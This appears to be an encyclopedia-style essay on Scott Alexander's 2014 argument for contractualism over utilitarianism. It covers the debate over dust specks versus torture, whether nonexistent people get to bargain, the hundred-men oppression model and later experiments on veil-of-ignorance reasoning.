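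The abandoned puzzle was Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to suffer fifty years of torture or for each of 3^^^3 people to get a speck of dust in the eye. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, 3 to the power of 3 to the power of 3 and so on, more than seven trillion threes high. A utilitarian who adds up harms will probably choose the torture. Alexander had claimed that the people involved, before they knew who was who, would all prefer the specks to a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of torture. The contract did seem to correct utilitarianism in this case.

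Shulman called this crazy, and the arithmetic supports him. Suppose there are N people, the torture would be T units bad for whoever suffered it, and a speck is s units bad. Behind a veil of ignorance, each person expects to lose

T/N if one of them is tortured, and s if everyone gets a speck.

They will choose the torture whenever N is greater than T/s. Fifty years is about 1.6 billion seconds. If each second of torture is as bad as a billion specks, T/s is about 1.6 × 10¹⁸, and 3^^^3 is vastly larger than that. Someone who thinks torture is a trillion times worse than this will still choose it.

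People do accept such trades. Shulman observed that they routinely run a one-in-a-few-billion risk of painful death for an extra second outside. Drivers accept a certain rate of agonising accidents to arrive sooner. If the group faced the choice a million times and always took the specks, each member would lose more than a week of life to blinking. If they always took the torture, each member's risk of being tortured would still be smaller than the chance of meteorites spelling out the King James Bible on the Moon.

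Hainish, another commenter, objected that people don't sign contracts accepting these risks, and thought signing one would make them drive more slowly. When Vulture asked why, Hainish said it was probably because people's preferences are inconsistent. That may be true, but it is odd support for a contract between ideal bargainers.

A bargainer could also refuse to accept any risk of torture, however small, to avoid a speck. This means giving up continuity, the assumption that even a terrible outcome becomes worth risking for a small gain once its probability is low enough. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, argues that this assumption is central to the disagreement between Harsanyi and Rawls. So a follower of Rawls could keep Alexander's original answer. But if they also refused any risk of painful death for a small gain, they could never step outside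 just to enjoy the sun.

Alexander replied, "You are right and I am sorry." He said he had meant that people would sign for the specks even if they weren't among those at risk. This is more plausible, but it is a different argument. An outsider with nothing at stake who signs for the specks is expressing a moral opinion about torture, and the contract was supposed to explain such opinions.

Douglas Knight, who had already questioned the essay's reliance on charitable preferences, broadened his objection. He argued that several of the cases in which contractualism was supposed to do better, including the specks, were disagreements about what individuals want or should want, and had little to do with how to combine those wants. Alexander agreed that contractualism and preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences instead of pleasure, might well give the same results, if they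 gave any.

This concession weakens his argument considerably. If the two theories always agree, the contract can't correct any of preference utilitarianism's bad conclusions. It can still correct a utilitarianism based on pleasure, as it does for people who don't want to become hedonium, but so can preference utilitarianism. Knight later said that he hadn't meant to claim a complete match, and that it would still be interesting to see how much could be achieved with weaker contracts.

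The contract could still offer a reason for counting preferences and a way for people with different values to live together. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, CarlShulman noted that moral practice includes terms for dealing with people who have different ideas of what is good. He wrote that most kinds of utilitarianism leave out those terms and, if followed with unlimited power, would require outcomes ruinous to almost everyone now alive. That is probably the best case for keeping the contract, and it makes the question of who counts as a party very important.

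### Who gets to bargain

The third passage Shulman quoted was about people who don't exist. Alexander had asked whether you would make a deal with a nonexistent person that whichever of you came to exist would help create the other. He said he wouldn't, because he had no desire to be brought into existence if he didn't already exist, and he took this as an excellent reason not to invite nonexistent people to the negotiation.

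Shulman rewrote the passage with an aristocrat as the speaker. The aristocrat doesn't want to be given wealth and power if he doesn't already have them, so he feels no obligation to lift anyone out of the peasantry and sees an excellent reason not to invite peasants. Alexander answered that if he were poor, he would want to be rich. blacktrance added that peasants, unlike nonexistent people, have preferences that can be ignored.

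RCF challenged that reply by asking why people behind the veil, who must already imagine having preferences before they are born, can't also imagine having preferences without existing. blacktrance answered that everyone behind the veil knows they will be born. This rule is coherent, but it assumes the answer by excluding merely possible people.

Shulman had explored where to draw this line on his blog two years earlier. The *Timeline of Carl Shulman publications* dates the first of two relevant posts, "Utilitarianism, contractualism, and self-sacrifice", to 8 May 2012. The post compares moral duties to fire insurance. If everyone knew whose houses would burn, only the owners of those houses would want insurance, and it would cost them as much as the repairs. People will agree to share more when they know less about what will happen to them.

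One of Shulman's examples was joining a bone marrow register. The chance that a new American donor would save a life was below 1 in 5,000, and the best charities in poor countries would save many times more lives for the same money. But Americans who know they are American can gain from a pact to register, because any of them might need a transplant. They have no such reason to make a pact about malaria unless the veil also hides their country. If it also hides whether they will exist at all, a world of a trillion people gives them a thousand times the chance of life that a world of a billion does, which could bring back the Repugnant Conclusion. Shulman also asked Alexander's readers to choose between a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of a few moments of bliss as a scrap of hedonium and a 1 in 10⁴⁰ chance of a normal human life, and anyone who picks the bliss has a reason to sign the hedonium contract.

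His other post, "Rawls' original position, potential people, and Pascal's Mugging", from 16 July 2012, offered a way to include potential people without this result. There are so many possible people that each has almost no chance of existing. Shulman supposed that an unborn soul might value an equal society at 1 unit and its own existence in that society at a billion. Because the soul is so unlikely to exist, it will still care more about how well actual people live than about the size of the population. Alexander was delighted and replaced his own passage with a remark that Shulman had "a neat way to solve that problem".

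RCF thought the calculation discounted only one side. If a soul's chance of existing is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, its billion units are worth 10⁻⁹¹. But if it must live in an equal society to benefit from one, the one unit it gains from equality is worth 10⁻¹⁰⁰, a billion times less. Shulman's solution works only if souls care about a society they will almost certainly never join. But then they are already altruists, and the veil no longer shows how self-interest leads to concern for others. RCF seems right, and the revised essay still relies on Shulman's solution.

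Counting the wishes of people who never exist has another strange effect, which the commenter ADifferentAnonymous illustrated with an empty planet and two buttons. The blue button creates a billion people who want a blue sky, and gives them one. The green button does the same for a billion people who want a green sky, but they will be slightly less happy, so blue seems better. Then the green button gets a dial with a hundred settings, each of which makes it create a different billion people. There are now a hundred times as many possible people who want a green sky. If their wishes count whether or not they exist, the green button comes out better, even though the dial hasn't improved either world.

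The economists de la Croix and Doepke (2021) avoid tiny chances of existence by imagining a fixed supply of souls that each live many times. A smaller population then only lengthens the wait between lives, which people can weigh without putting a value on never existing. They treat reincarnation as a metaphor, but a bargainer who expects only one life might reasonably ask why the metaphor should guide the choice.

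The contract might also leave out many beings that do exist or will. A commenter on Slate Star Codex raised the cases of animals and mentally disabled orphans, who can't negotiate, and future generations, who can do nothing for people alive now. Self-interested bargainers might even require each other to use up natural resources. The commenter Said Achmiz accepted the result for animals and the orphans, saying they have no moral significance, but thought future generations were a harder case. Vulture proposed a veil so thick that nobody could tell whether they would be a human or a chimpanzee. That would protect chimpanzees, but as Harald K, another commenter, pointed out, people can't use the veil to decide who belongs behind it.

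MugaSofer applied the problem to artificial minds. If only people who already exist can take part, they have no selfish reason to promise not to enslave future AIs, and they may gain a good deal by planning to enslave them. MugaSofer thought this wildly unethical, and added that the same reasoning applies to every human not yet born.

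## The follow-up of September 2014 and later work on the same idea

*Cooperation Un-Veiled*, which Alexander posted on Slate Star Codex on 4 September 2014, is about the king who refuses to sign. Alexander still thought that a veil of ignorance, put in exactly the right place, leads to something like utilitarianism. But real kings know they are kings, so he tried to work out what selfish people would agree to if they all knew their own positions.

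His model is a society of a hundred men, named Mr. 1 to Mr. 100 in order of strength. They meet in random pairs, and the stronger man can always oppress the weaker one without risk. A god enforces every oath but does not otherwise intervene. The men can therefore make perfect contracts, as in the Economists' Paradise, but unlike there, force is not banned.

Suppose an act of oppression gives the oppressor 1 unit of utility and costs the victim r. Mr. k is the stronger man in about k of every hundred meetings and the weaker man in the rest, so if every meeting ends in oppression, he gets

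k − (100 − k) × r.

He will want a ban if his net gain is negative, that is, if r is greater than k/(100 − k). If someone steals $10, the thief gains what the victim loses, so r is 1. Mr. 25 then gains 25 units and loses 75, so he wants theft banned. Mr. 99 gains 99 and loses 1, so he doesn't. But breaking someone's ribs after a bad day might hurt the victim a hundred times as much as it cheers up the attacker. Mr. 99 would then gain 99 units and lose 100, so even he would want it banned.

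This suggests a ladder of agreements, in which the weakest men ban nearly all oppression and the strongest ban only the most wasteful kinds. Alexander recognised the pattern from his own work. A senior doctor told him to arrive at nine, although the doctor was usually in a meeting until ten. Alexander wasted an hour on most days so that the doctor would not have to wait on the one day a week when the meeting might finish on time. He concluded that the arrangement valued the doctor's time at least seven times as highly as his own, although the figure would be four in a five-day week. He found it repugnant that poorer people would have to meet a stricter standard, but the richest 1% would still have to give to charity whenever a gift helped the recipient a hundred times as much as it cost them.

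But the ladder fails, because Mr. 51 and everyone above him will refuse to ban theft. Mr. 50 can predict that nobody strong enough to rob him will sign. He would give up theft and get no protection in return, so he refuses too. Mr. 49 is then in the same position, and so on down to Mr. 2. The ban on breaking ribs fails in the same way, because the only person Mr. 99 needs protection from is Mr. 100, who has no reason to sign. Whichever men sign a ban, the strongest of them loses by it.

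Alexander called this "a stupid result" and compared it to a prisoner's dilemma that two players repeat exactly a hundred times. Nobody can punish cheating in the last round, so both players cheat then. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Players who don't know how many rounds there are can avoid this, and Alexander wondered if the men could avoid it by not knowing how many of them there were. He wanted to write a novel about kind aliens, all perfect game theorists, whose planet collapses into total war when someone takes a census.

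The two cases differ, though. Both players in the repeated dilemma do better if they always cooperate than if they always cheat, so they share an interest in finding a way to cooperate. But Mr. 100 does worse under a ban. Cancelling the census would help only if it kept him from knowing that he was the strongest, which would be another veil of ignorance.

### If the weak can pay, or sometimes win

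Alexander didn't consider side payments like those in the Economists' Paradise in this model, and they change the result. Suppose r is 3, and in each meeting the weaker man pays the stronger one 2 units to leave him alone. The stronger man gets 2 instead of 1, and the weaker man loses 2 instead of 3. Over a hundred meetings, Mr. 100 gets 200 units instead of 100, while Mr. 1 loses 196 instead of 296. The agreement no longer unravels, because the strongest man who signs it now earns the most from it. As with the bullies, a suitable payment exists whenever the harm exceeds the gain, which here means whenever r is greater than 1.

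But in this society nobody's money is safe. Mr. 100 can take the 2 units and then break the victim's ribs anyway. He has a reason to accept payment for holding back only if he can't do both, or if the victim offers something that is hard to take by force, such as skilled work. One of Alexander's examples allows a deal. A wallet thief gets only small change, while the victim has to replace every card and licence. Both do better if the victim hands over the cash, plus a little extra, and keeps the wallet. The victim is still being mugged, though, and would prefer a world in which muggers had to ask permission.

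Alexander suggested three variants and left them for someone with more time or mathematical ability. In one, fights are partly random, and a man's chance of winning is his own strength divided by the two men's combined strength. Alexander didn't calculate the result. If each man's number is his strength, Mr. 100 beats Mr. 1 about 99% of the time but beats Mr. 99 only slightly more than half the time. Averaged over all his opponents, he wins 69.3% of his fights and loses 30.7%, so he favours a general ban once r exceeds 69.3/30.7, or roughly 2.3. At that point, everyone weaker favours it too. The ban must protect only those who sign, because otherwise Mr. 100 could refuse to sign and keep attacking people who had sworn not to attack him.

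If r is below 2.3, Mr. 100 will reject a general ban but may still agree to a narrower one. Two men both gain from a truce if the stronger is less than r times as strong as the weaker. With r at 1.5, Mr. 100 will make peace with Mr. 67 and everyone stronger, and keep oppressing the rest. This looks more like aristocracy than utilitarianism. Even so, the random variant is the most promising of the three, because it makes the strong really uncertain whether they will win and doesn't require anyone to imagine being a fetus.

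Another variant is a meta-agreement, in which each man promises to respect the men below him if those above him do the same. Mr. 100 has nobody above him and so nothing to gain, and this agreement also unravels. The last variant lets men form coalitions. Kings behave partly because their subjects might overthrow them, and Alexander thought Bismarck had introduced social welfare with this in mind. But the powerful can form coalitions too, and he suspected nobody could calculate the outcome. If so, perhaps nobody could be sure of winning, and everyone would have some reason to accept rules against oppression.

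### Prisoners and angels

A bargain between people who know their positions offers nothing to those too weak to threaten anyone. Alexander took up this problem later in September in *Bottomless Pits Of Suffering*, where he imagined a prosperous town whose people happily chip in for a sick neighbour. Then an explorer finds hundreds of people trapped in misery in a pit on the outskirts. The Pit Gods will release a few of them only in return for lavish sacrifices, and the townspeople cover the pit with a tarp.

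His real examples were nursing homes and prisons. Some of his elderly patients had attempted suicide solely to get out of their nursing homes, and he wrote that at least 5% of prison inmates are raped every year. Everyone outside could easily agree to look out for one another and forget about the people inside. He worried that this was "too easy an out". Within a month, he had returned to the veil of ignorance, which he had tried to do without, and concluded that people would need one, or a good simulation of one, to even begin to care.

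A commenter, suntzuanime, replied that most people already care about their own group and ignore everyone else, so it was odd to count this against a theory. It is odd only if the theory is supposed to describe how people behave, whereas Alexander wanted a theory under which their behaviour could be wrong.

Two later essays return to bargains made before birth. *The Hour I First Believed*, which appeared on Slate Star Codex on April Fools' Day 2018, contains the exchange between a rich person and a poor one who might have been in each other's place. It then applies the idea to superintelligent AIs in different universes, which work out what the others would agree to and merge their values. They could weight each AI's values by its strength, for example 60 to 40. But an AI that thinks it might have been the weak one could prefer to give the weak more weight, and Alexander suggested that the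 pact might then maximise everyone's total utility. This would answer Mr. 100 if he cared how he would have fared as Mr. 1, but the hundred men, as Alexander described them, don't care about that.

In March 2025 he used the veil again in *More Drowning Children*, an Astral Codex Ten post about Peter Singer's argument that someone who ought to rescue a drowning child nearby also ought to help people dying far away. In Alexander's version, you inherit a cabin downstream from a vast city, and a drowning child floats past every hour. To decide what you owe these children, he imagines angelic intelligences who know they will become humans but not which ones. They agree that everyone will pay into a common pot for people in terrible situations, but they keep the contributions modest because the rich could defect after they are born. If a child is drowning right now, they deputise whoever is closest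 to rescue the child, and ideally pay that person from the pot.

No such pot exists in the real world. Alexander concludes that you should still rescue a child who is drowning near you, partly because other people follow this rule and would rescue yours. In his view, you don't have to save every child who passes the cabin, and giving money as if the pot existed is "virtuous, but not obligatory".

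This is a considerable retreat from 2014, when he told blacktrance that people should act as if they had made every contract they would have made. Now the obligation depends largely on whether others are keeping the bargain, which makes the theory easier to live by and much closer to the contractarianism blacktrance was defending. But the remaining duty is mostly owed to neighbours who might return the favour. Helping people abroad who are dying of cheaply curable diseases becomes optional, even though the angels would certainly have agreed to it.

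### How readers received it

Some of the essay's first readers were moved by it. Rob Miles, commenting on Slate Star Codex, said the Invisible Nation reminded him strongly of the last verse of the hymn "I Vow to Thee My Country", which describes another country whose armies nobody can count. So8res, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that very similar ideas had been "my first muses" and had led him to work there full time on AI safety. He had those ideas before he read the essay, so his comment is evidence of their appeal, not of the essay's influence. Another commenter wrote only, "Have you read Scanlon? Please read Scanlon."

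Nintil, in the collection of Alexander's ethical writings, describes him as a utilitarian in theory but not in practice, who had recently been adding contractualism to give ethics a more solid basis. On this reading, Alexander favors his own picture of how the world should look whenever it conflicts with utilitarianism. This fits how he adjusted the bargain over bullying until it gave the answer he wanted. No academic philosopher seems to have replied to the essay in print, but researchers have independently studied two of its central ideas.

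### Does imagining a veil change people's minds?

Alexander often asked his readers whether they would sign a contract, and assumed that they would answer as utilitarians if they didn't know what position they would hold. In *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019) tested something close to this by having people consider a dilemma from behind a veil of ignorance and then answer an ordinary version of it. These people then made more utilitarian choices in a classic philosophical dilemma, a medical dilemma and a policy decision about self-driving cars, and were more likely to choose the more effective of two charities when making a real donation.

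Huang and colleagues attributed the effect to impartial thinking. They ruled out the possibilities that people were sticking to their first answer, or that the exercise just got them thinking about probabilities or other people's points of view.

A later experiment is closer to Alexander's problem with the king, because some of the participants stood to lose. Huang, Bernhard and colleagues, in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked who should get scarce ventilators during the COVID-19 pandemic. Older participants normally opposed favouring younger patients, but they supported it when asked which policy they would want if they didn't know whether they were younger or older. The first study had 414 participants, and a replication had 1,276. So an imaginary contract can persuade even people who know their own position, although nobody in the study had to give up a ventilator.

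Greene, Huang and Bazerman argue in *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good* that the results support consequentialism. This goes too far, because if participants treat every position as equally likely, they are using Harsanyi's method and it isn't surprising that they reach his conclusion. A follower of Rawls would say that they should never have considered the odds. The results do show that the method persuades people, but Dworkin could reply that the veil of ignorance only draws their attention to what is fair.

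*‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* reports that people who were more willing to sacrifice one person to save several were no more impartial than others about altruism or self-sacrifice. The charity and ventilator experiments are therefore better evidence of concern for the greater good than experiments that use trolley dilemmas.

### Approximating an agreement

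The essay's other main idea, that everyday morality is a rough summary of an ideal agreement, has a close counterpart in cognitive science. Resource-rational contractualism holds that people approximate the agreements they would reach with unlimited time and information, and choose how much effort to put into doing so. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, describe a range of methods. Bringing everyone together to negotiate takes the most effort, imagining the negotiation takes less, and following a rule that earlier bargains have settled takes the least.

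Another shortcut is to imagine what would happen if everyone followed a rule. One of Alexander's fish farmers can work out, without consulting the other 999, that the lake will be ruined if everybody switches off their filters. People can also agree on how much weight to give each other's welfare and then maximise the weighted total. This is utilitarianism as an approximation to a contract, much as Alexander described it. Levine and colleagues consider equal weights a reasonable default.

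They also offer a formula for choosing between methods. It uses Nash's product of gains as the measure of a good agreement. If method m leads to arrangement xₘ, Δuᵢ is person i's gain over not cooperating, and C is the cost of using the method, the best method is the one with the highest expected value of

Δu₁(xₘ) × Δu₂(xₘ) × … × Δuₙ(xₘ) − C.

Suppose following a rule gives a product of 20 and takes 1 unit of effort, while imagining the whole negotiation gives 25 and takes 8. After subtracting the effort, the rule scores higher, 19 to 17.

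Unlike Nash's solution, however, this formula can give a different answer when the units of one person's utility change. If those units are halved in size, both products double, to 40 and 50, while the costs stay the same. Imagining the negotiation now scores higher, 42 to 39, although nothing about the people has changed. Fixing this requires a common scale for utilities and costs, which brings back the comparisons between people that bargaining was supposed to avoid. Levine and colleagues present the formula as only one possible version, so the general idea can hold without it.

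Levine and colleagues cite psychological research in which people use a variety of these shortcuts when their decisions affect others. This supports the claim that people save effort in moral reasoning. It is weaker evidence that people are approximating an agreement, since someone trying to maximise total well-being would also need shortcuts, and Levine and colleagues accept that other moral theories could have their own. They propose that AI systems work this way too, following simple rules in routine cases and simulating a negotiation when the stakes justify the extra computation.
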